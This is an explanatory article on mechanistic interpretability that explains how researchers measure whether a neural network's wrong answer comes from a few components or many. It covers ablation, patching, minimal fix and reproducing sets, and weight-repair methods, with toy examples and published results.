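# Measuring how distributed a neural network's failure is

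## What counts as a failure, a component and a cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parts, and mechanistic interpretability studies how those parts produce an output. When a network gives a wrong answer, researchers in this field often look for the part responsible. They may find a single attention head, one of the small units that move information around inside a language model, or they may find hundreds of small contributions, none of which makes much difference alone. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure where a failure falls between those extremes.

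Component blame is the claim that a failure is due to a small, named set of components. A component is any unit of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately. To test a claim of component blame, researchers first have to specify what the failure is, which components are candidates, and what "due to" means.

### Failure as a lead for the wrong answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting the token with the highest logit becomes the output. An image classifier does the same with one logit per class. A failure on one input therefore has a natural measure, the wrong-answer lead:

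wrong-answer lead = logit of the wrong output − logit of the right output

The network fails when the lead is above zero. When there are many possible wrong outputs, the lead is that of the strongest one, so a researcher who claims to have repaired an error has to check that no other wrong output now ranks first.

The wrong-answer lead also goes by other names. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use the "correct-class margin", which is the negative of the lead. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, study an unusually clean kind of real failure, in which a model working through a determinant or an integral writes a single wrong plus or minus sign and does the remaining arithmetic correctly. Their "sign lead" is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign,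 which equals the wrong-answer lead when the model wrote the wrong sign.

Probability is a more familiar scale than logit difference, but it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of scale also affects which components look important. In a study of how the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Counting right and wrong answers is cruder still, since a component can change the logit difference a lot without changing its sign.

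Some failures belong to a whole class of inputs. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models short lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses, and all four GPT-2 models failed on every prompt that needed four. For a class, one can report the average lead or the share of inputs with a lead above zero. But an average lead of 1 could mean that the model fails on every input by 1, or that it fails on half by 5 and succeeds on the other half by 3. The components behind the error may also differ from one input to the next, so it is safer to measure each input separately and then combine the results.

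To find which parts of a network are peculiar to failing, a researcher needs to compare a failing input with a matched correct case, which is an input as similar as possible that the network gets right. In each of the five models Agarwal and colleagues tested, the same few late layers contributed most to the wrong sign in errors and to the right sign in correct answers. The team then found a direction in the network's internal state that favoured a minus sign, and subtracted it at those layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, on the integrals, this repaired 21 of 26 wrongly written minus signs but also broke all 24 correct ones. The intervention had therefore affected the mechanism for writing minus signs, whether right or wrong, although a test on the errors alone would have suggested that the team had found the source of the error.

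### The parts that can take the blame

Most current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer adds to it. A typical layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block consists of neurons and processes each token's stream separately. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the heads and neurons compute. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix to produce the logits.

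Since everything enters by addition, the final stream is a sum (leaving aside constant terms):

final stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all neurons

Once the final rescaling is fixed, the logits are linear in this sum, so the wrong-answer lead also splits into one piece per component. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses an exact sum of this kind for the logit of a predicted token. In a failure, some pieces increase the wrong answer's lead and others reduce it. Rai and colleagues found this in the parentheses errors. Many heads and neurons promote closing parentheses with varying reliability, and the errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head alone picked the right token more often than the full model did.

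Each component's term in the sum measures only what that component adds directly to the final residual stream. An early head may instead affect the output by changing what a later neuron computes. That effect appears in the neuron's term, so tracing it back to the head requires an intervention.

The number of components that a failure can involve depends on the granularity, or choice of unit. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. For a model of the same architecture, Oskin counts individual neurons and individual channels within heads, which gives 46,080. A failure confined to one MLP block on the first count might involve 300 neurons on the second. Percentages don't help much, because one block in 156 and 300 units in 46,080 are both roughly 0.65 percent, yet only the first sounds like a failure in a single place.

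No level of component is obviously the right one. Sharkey and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues survey the candidates in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) and describe a trade-off. Layers are few enough to test exhaustively, but each does so many things that naming one explains little. Neurons are more precise, but there are too many possible sets of them to test, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Directions in the residual stream can be used instead of components.

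Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this trade-off on ordinary tasks, not failures. Their five main models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. With one standard scoring method, a median of 88.6 percent of the heads and blocks important to a single example belonged to a set shared by at least half the task's examples. But disabling that set hurt its own task only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's set did. Neuron sets were much more specific to their task, but the shared portion fell to 3.9 percent. If failures behave the same way, a block blamed for a failure may be one that every task relies on, and a blamed set of neurons may not recur when the network repeats the mistake.

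Weights and connections can serve as units too. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits weight matrices into subcomponents and treats one as unimportant on a given input to the extent that disabling it, partly or fully, leaves the output unchanged. With connections, the measured result also depends on which ones the test keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues searched for the connections that matter in a simple copying task. The selected set's measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of the components involved than when it kept only the selected connections.

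### Causes: what changes when a component changes

Work on components mostly relies on a counterfactual notion of cause, which Mueller and colleagues trace to the philosopher David Lewis: one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. Applied to a component, the test is to hold the input fixed, change the component's output, and compare:

effect = lead in the normal run − lead with the component changed

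If the effect is larger than the original lead, the change has removed the failure.

The crudest change is ablation, which replaces the component's output with something uninformative. A transformer has no "off" value, so researchers substitute zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated input. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add another option, the constant that increases the loss least. They point out that ablation deletes the information the component carried but can also feed later layers a misleading signal, which they call spoofing. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, for the median component, this constant caused 11.1 percent of the loss that zero did and 33.0 percent of the loss that the average did. This suggests that most of the loss from zero ablation of a typical component is due to spoofing.

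The choice of replacement value affects some tests more than others. Oskin removed a set of components that carried an ordinary, confident prediction. The prediction changed in 81 percent of cases when the set was replaced with zeros, 74 percent with averages and 75 percent with values from another input. When Oskin instead kept the set and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, but in only 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with values from another input. Zeros seem to overstate how well the set works alone, because they also remove the many contributions that had been working against the prediction.

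Ablation can also put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many kinds of intervention. It can be harmless, or it can activate hidden pathways and give a misleading result. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that indiscriminate damage pushes a network towards uniform guessing, which by itself shrinks a wrong answer's lead. The remedy is to compare the intervention with a control of the same size. For example, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a random direction as large as their minus direction, and this flipped 1 of 923 signs.

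Patching is a more targeted intervention that uses a pair of inputs, such as a failing one and its matched correct case. The researcher runs the network on both and stores the internal values, then reruns it on one input with the chosen component's output copied in from the other run. Patching can reveal only components that handle the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of correct case determines what the experiment can find.

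The copying can go in either direction, and the two directions test different things:

- Copying from the correct run into the failing run tests necessity. If the error disappears, it needed what the component was supplying.
- Copying from the failing run into the correct run tests sufficiency. If the error appears, the component's output was enough to produce it, given that the rest of the network runs as usual.

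Testing whether activating a component causes an error is different from testing whether switching it off fixes the error. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a simple logic example, which carries over to errors. If an error occurs when either of two components is active, activating one is enough to cause it, but switching off only one doesn't fix it. If the error requires both, switching off either one fixes it, but activating one alone doesn't cause it. Sign errors show an asymmetry in practice. Agarwal and colleagues patched average activations from correct runs into failing ones and repaired almost nothing, whereas in Mistral-Small the reverse patch, at the highest dose, broke 79 of 107 correct answers.

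Both ideas also apply to sets of components. A fix set is one whose removal or adjustment turns the wrong output into the right one. A reproducing set is one that still produces the wrong output when the other candidates are ablated.

### Four toy failures

Real networks mix all these complications, so it helps to have cases where the answer is known in advance. One such setup has ten candidate components that can push for the wrong answer, while everything else in the network pushes for the right answer with a fixed strength r. The network fails when the candidates' combined push exceeds r, and the wrong-answer lead is the combined push minus r.

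| Toy failure | What the ten candidates do | Combined push | r | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Single source | One pushes 5, the others 0 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| B. Even spread, wide margin | Each pushes 0.5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| C. Even spread, narrow margin | Each pushes 0.5 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| D. Redundant pair | Either of two alone supplies 5, and both together also supply 5; the others push 0 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

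Ablating a candidate sets its push to zero and leaves r and the other candidates unchanged. This is simpler than ablation in a real network, where the result depends on the replacement value and the remaining components sometimes partly compensate for the ablated one.

A, B and D have the same lead, so nobody could tell them apart by their output. D is the either-or case from above and the only one of the four in which the pushes do not simply add together.

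B and C have identical candidates and differ only in the strength of the opposition. Philosophers and computer scientists who work on causation illustrate this contrast with elections. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern hold that each supporter of a candidate who wins 11–0 is less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) puts each supporter's degree of responsibility at 1/6 in the 11–0 win, because five other votes would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, and at 1 in the 6–5 win. The degree also depends on granularity. If two voters control the eleven votes in blocks of eight and three, the one with eight has a degree of 1.

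Something like B occurs in practice. In Phi-4, one of the models Agarwal and colleagues studied, about 15 late layers contribute to the sign, and the median lead on determinant errors is 17.8 logits.

We measure spread to decide what to do next. If a failure looks like A, it makes sense to search for the component responsible and study it closely. If the failure depends on a larger set, the search has to cover combinations, since testing one component at a time can miss it. If the contributions are so many and so small that listing them would not help predict the next error, it is probably better to look for another kind of explanation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest one for the sign errors, about two thirds of which were wrongly written minus signs. Written mathematics marks negative numbers with a sign and usually leaves positive ones unmarked, so a model trained on such text may have learned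 to expect a minus.

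## The smallest set of components whose change fixes the failure

The most direct way to measure the spread of a failure is to count how many components have to change before the network gets the answer right. Suppose S is a set of components and lead(S) is the wrong-answer lead after ablating all of them. Then S is a fix set if

lead(S) < 0

and it is minimal if no smaller part of S has the same effect. The measure is the size of the smallest fix set.

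A minimal fix set need not be the smallest one. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 2.5, and four components add 3, 1, 1 and 1 to its lead. Removing the first component fixes the error, and so does removing the other three. Both sets are minimal because neither includes a component it could do without, but the second is three times as large. A search that stops at the first minimal set it finds can therefore make a failure look more distributed than it is.

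### Counting in the toy failures

| Toy failure | Lead | Size of smallest fix set | Number of fix sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Single source | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Even spread, wide margin | 2.2 | 5 | 252 |
| C. Even spread, narrow margin | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| D. Redundant pair | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |

In A, ablating the single source fixes the failure. In B, each ablation reduces the wrong answer's lead of 2.2 by 0.5, so four ablations leave a lead of 0.2, and ablating any five of the ten sources fixes the failure. In D, both members of the pair must be ablated, even though either one can reproduce the error by itself.

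In C, removing any one component is enough despite the even spread, because the wrong answer leads by only 0.2. When all the pushes are equal, the size of the smallest fix set is

size = ⌊lead / push⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives 5 for B (2.2 / 0.5 = 4.4) and 1 for C (0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4). So the count depends on the margin of the error as well as on its spread, and a size of 1 does not show that one component is responsible.

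Reporting the lead and the number of fix sets alongside the size helps. A has one fix set of size 1 and C has ten, so anyone who attributes C's failure to one component has to explain why the other nine aren't responsible. But having only one fix set of size 1 doesn't prove that the failure is concentrated in that component. If nine components each push 0.5 toward the error, a tenth pushes 0.6 and the lead is 0.55, then only the tenth can fix the error alone, although it supplies just 12 percent of the push.

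### Searching for a fix set

Trying every set of components is possible with ten candidates but not in a real network. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which detects a small pattern. These filters form about 258 million pairs and 2 trillion triples.

Ranked removal is the simplest shortcut. The researcher ablates each component alone, records how far the lead falls, and sorts the components by that drop. They then keep removing components from the top of the list until the lead turns negative, and put each one back in turn to check whether the failure stays fixed without removing it. If the contributions add up, this finds the smallest fix set. It fails on D, where ablating any single candidate changes nothing, so all ten tie at zero and the redundant pair could be anywhere in the list.

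Shah and colleagues get around this by ablating many components at once. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works as follows on a misclassified image:

1. Set a random 5 percent of the filters to zero and record the lead. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random sets.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the lead from which filters were left in. Each filter's coefficient estimates how much it adds to the lead.
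3. Do the same for 50 randomly chosen reference images. For each filter, subtract its average coefficient on the reference images from its coefficient on the failing image, and divide by the standard error.
4. Ablate the k filters with the highest scores, where the researcher chooses k.

D shows why the regression helps. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the ten candidates independently with a probability of 5 percent. The lead drops by 5 only when both members of the pair are ablated. With enough samples, the best linear fit gives each of the two a coefficient of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and gives the other eight 0. The pair now ranks highest, and removing the top two fixes the error. The fitted model still greatly underestimates the effect of removing both, predicting a drop of 0.5 instead of 5. In ResNet-50, COAR's predictions for new random ablations correlated at 0.65 with the measured results,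 compared with 0.34 for predictions based on ablating one filter at a time.

Shah and colleagues applied this method to an image of a ballpoint pen that ResNet-50 had classified as a keyboard. Ablating three filters, about 0.01 percent of the total, corrected the answer. The method could fix every misclassified image in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one image at a time, with a median drop in accuracy of 0.2 percent. More than a quarter of the ablated filters came from three convolutional layers near the output.

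Three is an upper bound on the size of the smallest fix set, because step 3 favours filters that matter little to other images and so passes over some that might have fixed the pen with fewer ablations. The number also doesn't distinguish a failure like A from one like C. Shah and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse and found that ablating a few filters was enough to make the network misclassify images it had got right. Since ablating a few filters can either correct an answer or break it, a small fix set may often reflect a narrow margin. A useful baseline would be the number of ablations needed to break a correct answer that leads by a similar amount.

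In one COAR experiment, the cause of the failure was known. The researchers trained a smaller classifier on data in which half of the aeroplane images contained a blue square, so it learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89 to 37 percent. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, COAR identified 25 of the network's 2,306 filters, and ablating them restored accuracy to 84 percent while changing accuracy on clean images by no more than 1 percent. Correcting this single planted association took 25 filters, so a count well above one need not mean that a failure has many causes.

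### Repairing weights

In a separate line of work called neural network repair, software engineers treat a wrong output as a bug and look for a small change to the weights that fixes it. Weights can take any value, so it is natural to minimise the size of the change rather than the number of weights changed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to find the smallest change within a single layer that fixes a failure. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, changing a weight can alter both how much a neuron contributes and which inputs activate it, so the output is generally not a linear function of the weight. Their method therefore uses two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active, and the second computes the output using that pattern.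 With the pattern fixed, the output on a given input is a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the second copy. The smallest repair can then be found by solving a linear program, which standard software does efficiently. The solver returns either the smallest repair in that layer or a proof that the layer has none.

"Smallest" depends on how one measures the change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the weights, while the ℓ∞ norm takes only the largest. Suppose a layer has ten weights. Raising one of them by 1 lowers the wrong answer's lead over the correct one by 2, and raising any of the others by 1 lowers it by 1. If the lead is 2.2, the smallest repair by the ℓ1 norm raises only the weight with the largest effect, by just over 1.1. The smallest repair by the ℓ∞ norm raises all ten by just over 0.2. In this example, the choice of norm alone determines whether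 the repair looks concentrated or spread out.

Even the ℓ1 norm does not reliably minimise the number of weights changed. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a toy network that gives the wrong one of two outputs the higher score. The smallest repair in one layer changes a single weight by 2.21. Allowing changes in two layers reduces the total change to 2.11, but this repair alters two weights, by 0.01 and 2.10. Their method splits the network at a chosen layer, proposes new values for the neurons there, and uses verification software to find the smallest change in each half that produces those values.

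Changing one weight by 0.01 can lower a later neuron's output from 10 to 0. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) therefore argues that a small change in weights is a poor proxy for a small change in behaviour. Its method keeps every existing weight and adds a small network that is active almost only in the region of inputs around the error. The paper proves that such a patch exists for any failing input of a ReLU network. If every failure has a local patch, finding one gives no evidence about where the failure came from.

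Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to counting the components that must change. Their tool, Arachne, considers only the weights that feed the output layer. For each weight, it computes how much changing it would affect the error and how much it currently contributes to the output. Arachne keeps a weight if no other weight scores higher on both measures. It then searches for new values with a swarm of 100 candidate repairs, each of which moves towards the best values that it and the swarm have found so far. Candidates score well if they correct the network's outputs on failing inputs and leave its correct outputs unchanged.

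Sohn and colleagues ran this method on three image classifiers that they had deliberately undertrained to produce plenty of errors. Some runs used five errors of the same type, such as cats classified as dogs, and others used five errors chosen at random. In both cases, the method selected about four to six weights per run. But over 30 runs, it selected 52 to 86 different weights for each error type and 101 to 150 for the random errors. If no run had reused a weight, the totals would have been around 130 to 170. The runs on random errors came fairly close to this limit, while the runs on a single error type often selected many of the same weights.

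The size of an individual fix would not have revealed this difference. A better way to find out whether a class of failures has a common source is to fix many of the failures separately and see how much the sets of components changed overlap.

Some repair methods change a number of components chosen in advance. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, point out that every neuron in a network may contribute to a wrong decision, but think it unhelpful to hold all of them responsible. They rank neurons by their average causal effect on the unwanted behaviour and then search for new weights for the top 10 percent. The repair works well, and on networks with a planted trigger it cut the trigger's success rate from over 98 percent to under 1 percent. But the 10 percent is a setting of the method, so it doesn't measure how many neurons were involved in the failure.

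### A small fix for a widespread cause

The parentheses errors that Rai and colleagues studied show that the size of a fix can differ greatly from the spread of the cause. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to three models with about 7 billion. All seven closed one or two parentheses correctly, but most did badly with three or four.

Rai and colleagues measured what each head and neuron adds directly to the logits. They counted a component as accurate on a task if it ranked the right token above the other three parenthesis tokens at least 70 percent of the time. Of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, 38 were accurate on exactly one of the four tasks, three on two tasks and one on three. None was accurate on all four. Of its 76,800 neurons, 626 were accurate on one task and only three on two. Most components also raised the logits of right and wrong tokens together,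 which Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion.

Rai and colleagues strengthened the reliable components instead of removing the unreliable ones. They ranked heads by how many tasks each was accurate on, then by how selectively each promoted the right token, and multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. GPT-2 XL had failed on every prompt needing three or four parentheses. With ten heads strengthened, it got almost all of them right, and five heads were enough for three parentheses. Strengthening 60 neurons instead had no effect on the three-parenthesis task. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 percent on every task, except for GPT-2 small on four parentheses, which the researchers could not explain.

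In Pythia-6.9b, more than one set of heads could fix the failure. Rai and colleagues compared their top five heads with the top five from a method based on activation patching. The two lists had one head in common. Strengthening that head alone did nothing, but strengthening the other four from either list brought accuracy to about 100 percent. These two sets of four don't overlap, so neither can be the only location of the error. In CodeLlama-7b, by contrast, strengthening the three heads common to both lists was enough.

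Adding components to a working fix can undo it. GPT-2 medium reached about 100 percent accuracy with ten heads strengthened. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads that matter earlier in the computation, accuracy fell to 4 percent, and with ten such heads it fell to almost zero. The toy models' rule that any set containing a fix set is also a fix set therefore doesn't hold in real networks, which makes a search that adds components one by one less trustworthy.

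Toy B shows how a small fix can correct a failure with a widespread cause. Ten components each push 0.5 for the wrong answer, against an opposition of 2.8. Suppose the opposition comes from a single head. Multiplying that head's output by 1.8 raises the opposition to 5.04, which is enough to beat the combined push of 5. The smallest fix by removal changes five components, while the smallest fix by strengthening changes only one. But that head was the only component pushing for the right answer, so strengthening it compensates for the ten components that cause the failure without changing them.

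The steering results show that the models already contain heads that can produce the right answer, which directly supports half of the explanation that unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. The steering experiments didn't change the unreliable components, so the evidence about them comes from their contributions to the logits. Rai and colleagues also warn that their synthetic prompts may have exaggerated the method's success. The gains on arithmetic were much smaller. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's multiplication accuracy from 14 to 35 percent, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition and subtraction problem wrong.

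### Commission and omission

Whether removing components can fix a failure depends on the type of failure. A network can fail by commission, where some components push it toward the wrong answer, or by omission, where the components that should supply the right answer contribute too little to outweigh the wrong one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found what look like failures of commission. They tested four language models with at most 8 billion parameters on problems that require repeating a simple step many times, such as tracking a coin through 50 flips or multiplying long numbers. The models wrote out their reasoning, and most errors occurred at a few kinds of step. At the token where an error first appeared, the researchers set the output of each attention head to zero, one head at a time.

 

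In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 784 heads, knocking out any one of four particular heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. Li and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 errors and 300 correct answers for each of two tasks. Single knockouts corrected errors in these samples too, and left the correct answers largely intact.

Removing any one of four heads fixes the error, so this case looks more like C than like A, which has one fix set. The heads might also form a chain, with the error depending on every head in it. Li and colleagues found that the models were less certain when they made these errors than when they were right, which is consistent with a narrow margin. Three of the four heads are in the first layer, where a change can affect every later layer. The result therefore shows that removing a head can fix the error, but it does not identify one head as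 the cause.

To use this during generation, Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose heads from a list of eight to ten, and knocked out the chosen heads whenever the main model was uncertain. Average accuracy over seven tasks rose by between 1.6 and 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 41.7 to 48.5 percent, and to 61.3 percent when the researchers supplied the exact locations of the errors. They also tried forbidding the model's original token and sampling another. This helped only marginally on one task and hurt on two others, so the benefit of the knockouts doesn't come only from making the model choose a different token.

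Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe failures of omission. They studied why a model can perform a task with one wording of the prompt and fail with another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found attention heads whose output, translated into vocabulary, describes the task. For an antonym task, for example, these heads produce words like "opposite". Other heads then retrieve the answer.

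Fewer of these task heads were active on prompts that led to wrong answers, and their output was weaker. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, the model sometimes named the film *The Blues Brothers*, in which the car appears, instead of Dodge. Yang and colleagues replaced the task heads' output on failing prompts with a scaled-up average of their output on successful ones. This corrected some of the failures and led more of the retrieval heads to promote the right answer.

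Removing components would be a poor way to investigate such a failure. Suppose that toy B has a matched correct case in which the same ten components push 0.5 each, but the opposition is 5.5 instead of 2.8. Ablating five of the ten fixes the failing case, yet all ten behave identically when the network succeeds. Only the opposition differs, and a search restricted to removals would miss it. If the wrong answer comes from thousands of weak associations, removing a few of them won't fix it, although strengthening a few heads might.

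The two kinds of failure can occur together. Yang and colleagues gave the model the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" before asking about the Bluesmobile. The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. The model answered "America", naming a country instead of a maker. Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. The task heads are only part of the mechanism, since their measured effect ranged from 10 to 90 percent of performance across 17 tasks.

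### Checks on a fix

With thousands of components to choose from, a search will usually find something that fixes a single error. The fix therefore has to work on failures that weren't used to choose it. Rai and colleagues tested on new prompts, but these differed from the old ones only in the number filled into the template. Shah and colleagues ran a harder test on CLIP, a model that matches images to text and can be fooled by misleading writing in a picture. They chose components using images with text added digitally. Ablating those components raised accuracy on photographs containing real misleading text from 54 to 86 percent.

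A fix also has to preserve correct answers, and overall accuracy is too coarse to show whether it does. When Sohn and colleagues repaired the classifier that mistook cats for dogs, its accuracy on the training images rose slightly, from 84.95 to 85.08 percent. The number of cats it classified as dogs fell by 27.5 percent in the training data and 21.3 percent in the test data. But the classifier also began to misclassify some dogs it had previously got right, because the repair had partly shifted the boundary between the two classes. Similarly, the edit to Llama's minus signs fixed most of the wrong ones but broke all the correct ones. The most informative correct answers to test are those that closely resemble the failures.

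Broader tests are still useful for detecting general damage. Rai and colleagues ran their three largest models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Strengthening 20 heads changed CodeLlama-7b's score from 30.5 to 29.9 percent and Llama2-7b's from 11.6 to 17.1 percent. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b by between 1 and 1.5 percent.

The size of a fix set means little unless the researcher states what kind of change they allowed. Fixing Toy B takes five components if they can only be removed, but may take only one if components can be strengthened. If a component near the output can take any value, it can produce the right output by itself, and almost every failure will have a fix of size 1. Comparing the fix with an equally large change to randomly chosen components helps rule out the most trivial fixes. In Sohn and colleagues'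 experiments on single errors, changing random weights in the last layer never repaired the error in 30 runs on any of the three networks, while changing the selected weights repaired it in 20 to 63 percent of runs. However, Arachne selects weights partly for their influence on the output. A stricter control would use weights that are just as influential but that the method did not link to the error.

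## The smallest set of components that reproduces the failure

The opposite of removing components until the failure disappears is to find out how little of the network is enough to produce it. If K is the set of components that the researcher keeps while ablating the other candidates, it is a reproducing set when

lead(only K kept) > 0

As with fix sets, K is minimal if no smaller part of it reproduces the failure, and the measure is the size of the smallest minimal set. A network with most of its components ablated often produces an unrelated output, so the wrong answer must score higher than every other output, not just the right answer.

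### The two counts side by side

| Toy failure | Size of smallest fix set | Size of smallest reproducing set | Number of reproducing sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Single source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Even spread, wide margin | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| C. Even spread, narrow margin | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| D. Redundant pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In B, the kept components have to overcome an opposition of 2.8. Five supply 2.5 and six supply 3, so six are needed to reproduce the failure. In C, the opposition is 4.8 and nine components supply only 4.5, so all ten are needed. In D, either member of the pair is enough.

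C looks as concentrated as A under removal alone, but the second count separates them. Only the first count separates D from A.

When n components push equally and their pushes add up, either count determines the other. Let k be the smallest number of pushers that can overcome the opposition. The failure disappears once only k − 1 of them remain, which means removing n − k + 1. The two sizes therefore add up to

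k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

The two counts sum to 11 in both B and C, so we can infer the ten pushers from the sum even though each count depends on the margin. Unequal pushes can lower this sum but not raise it. In the earlier example, four components add 3, 1, 1 and 1 to a wrong answer that leads by 2.5, so the opposition is 3.5. Removing the largest component fixes the failure, and reproducing the failure takes the largest and one other. The sum is therefore 3, whereas four equal pushers would give 5.

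### Every fix set meets every reproducing set

The same example illustrates a more general relation, that each fix set shares at least one component with each reproducing set. The example has three minimal reproducing sets, each made up of the large component and one of the small ones, and two minimal fix sets, the large component alone and the three small ones together.

If adding pushers never removes the failure, a set F is a fix set exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal reproducing set. Suppose F contains no member of some reproducing set. Ablating F leaves that reproducing set intact, so the failure continues and F is not a fix set. Conversely, if F is not a fix set, the components that remain after ablating F still produce the error, so they contain a minimal reproducing set that shares no member with F.

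The same relation appears in reliability theory. A path set is a group of parts that keeps a machine running as long as they all work, and a cut set is a group that stops the machine if they all break. If we treat producing the error as the machine running, reproducing sets are path sets and fix sets are cut sets. C is like ten parts in series, where any single breakdown stops the machine, and D is like two parts in parallel.

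Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis applies the relation to faulty devices such as electronic circuits. If we have a description of how each part should behave, we may be able to infer from the device's output that certain groups of parts can't all be working properly. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are the minimal sets of parts that include at least one from every such group. Nobody has such a description for the parts of a neural network, such as a particular attention head, so we can use a fix set to identify components we could change to remove the error, but not to conclude that any of them is broken.

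Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the relation for neural networks whether or not they fail. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that preserves the network's behaviour when everything else is ablated. A blocking set contains at least one component of every circuit. They show that the smallest circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one component of every blocking set.

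The proof assumes that enlarging a circuit never breaks it, and opposing components can violate this. Suppose three candidates push toward the wrong answer by 3, 1.5 and −2 (the third favors the right answer), against a fixed opposition of 2. The wrong answer leads by 0.5. Keeping only the first candidate gives a lead of 1, so it reproduces the error alone. But removing only the second gives a lead of −1, so the second is a fix set that shares no member with the reproducing set. The first candidate reproduces the error alone because that test also ablates the third, which opposes it. A set that shares a member with every minimal reproducing set still fixes the failure, but a fix set no longer has to share a member with each of them.

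Real networks violate the assumption. Oskin removed components from language models one after another and found that, for 11 to 28 percent of predictions, removing more components restored a token that removing fewer had changed. Keeping more components didn't always preserve more predictions either. In Llama-3.2-1B, four increasingly large sets preserved the prediction in 12, 12, 0 and 38 percent of cases.

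Hadad and colleagues address this by requiring a circuit to keep the output close to the full network's for every value that the other components could take over a whole range of inputs. If any mixture of those values is also allowed, adding components to the circuit cannot break it, because it already met the requirement for whatever values the new components take. But on a small image classifier, the search with certified guarantees took about 90 minutes per circuit, compared with a tenth of a second for the ordinary version.

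### A search on ordinary predictions

The most detailed counts for language models come from Oskin, who studied ordinary predictions, not failures. Oskin's main model is GPT-2-sized and has 46,080 neurons and attention channels. Oskin selected tokens that the model ranked first with a probability of at least 0.3.

To find which components are necessary for a prediction, Oskin ranked them by their signed direct contributions to the predicted token's logit. Removing components from the top of this list changed the predicted token after a median of 13 removals. That median excludes the 27 percent of predictions for which no such removal changed the token.

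The search for a set that can produce the prediction has three steps:

1. **Seed.** Keep the components whose removal changed the prediction, or the main contributors if no removal did. Set all other components to zero at the position where the model makes the prediction.
2. **Restore.** Some kept components are now starved, because the components that normally feed them are gone. Find the one that falls furthest short of its usual contribution and put its suppliers back until it recovers. Repeat until the model produces the original token.
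3. **Prune.** Discard members that the set can do without, and stop when removing any one of the rest would change the output.

The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median set of 8 components, or 0.017 percent of the model. When it failed, it had typically restored hundreds of components without recovering the token.

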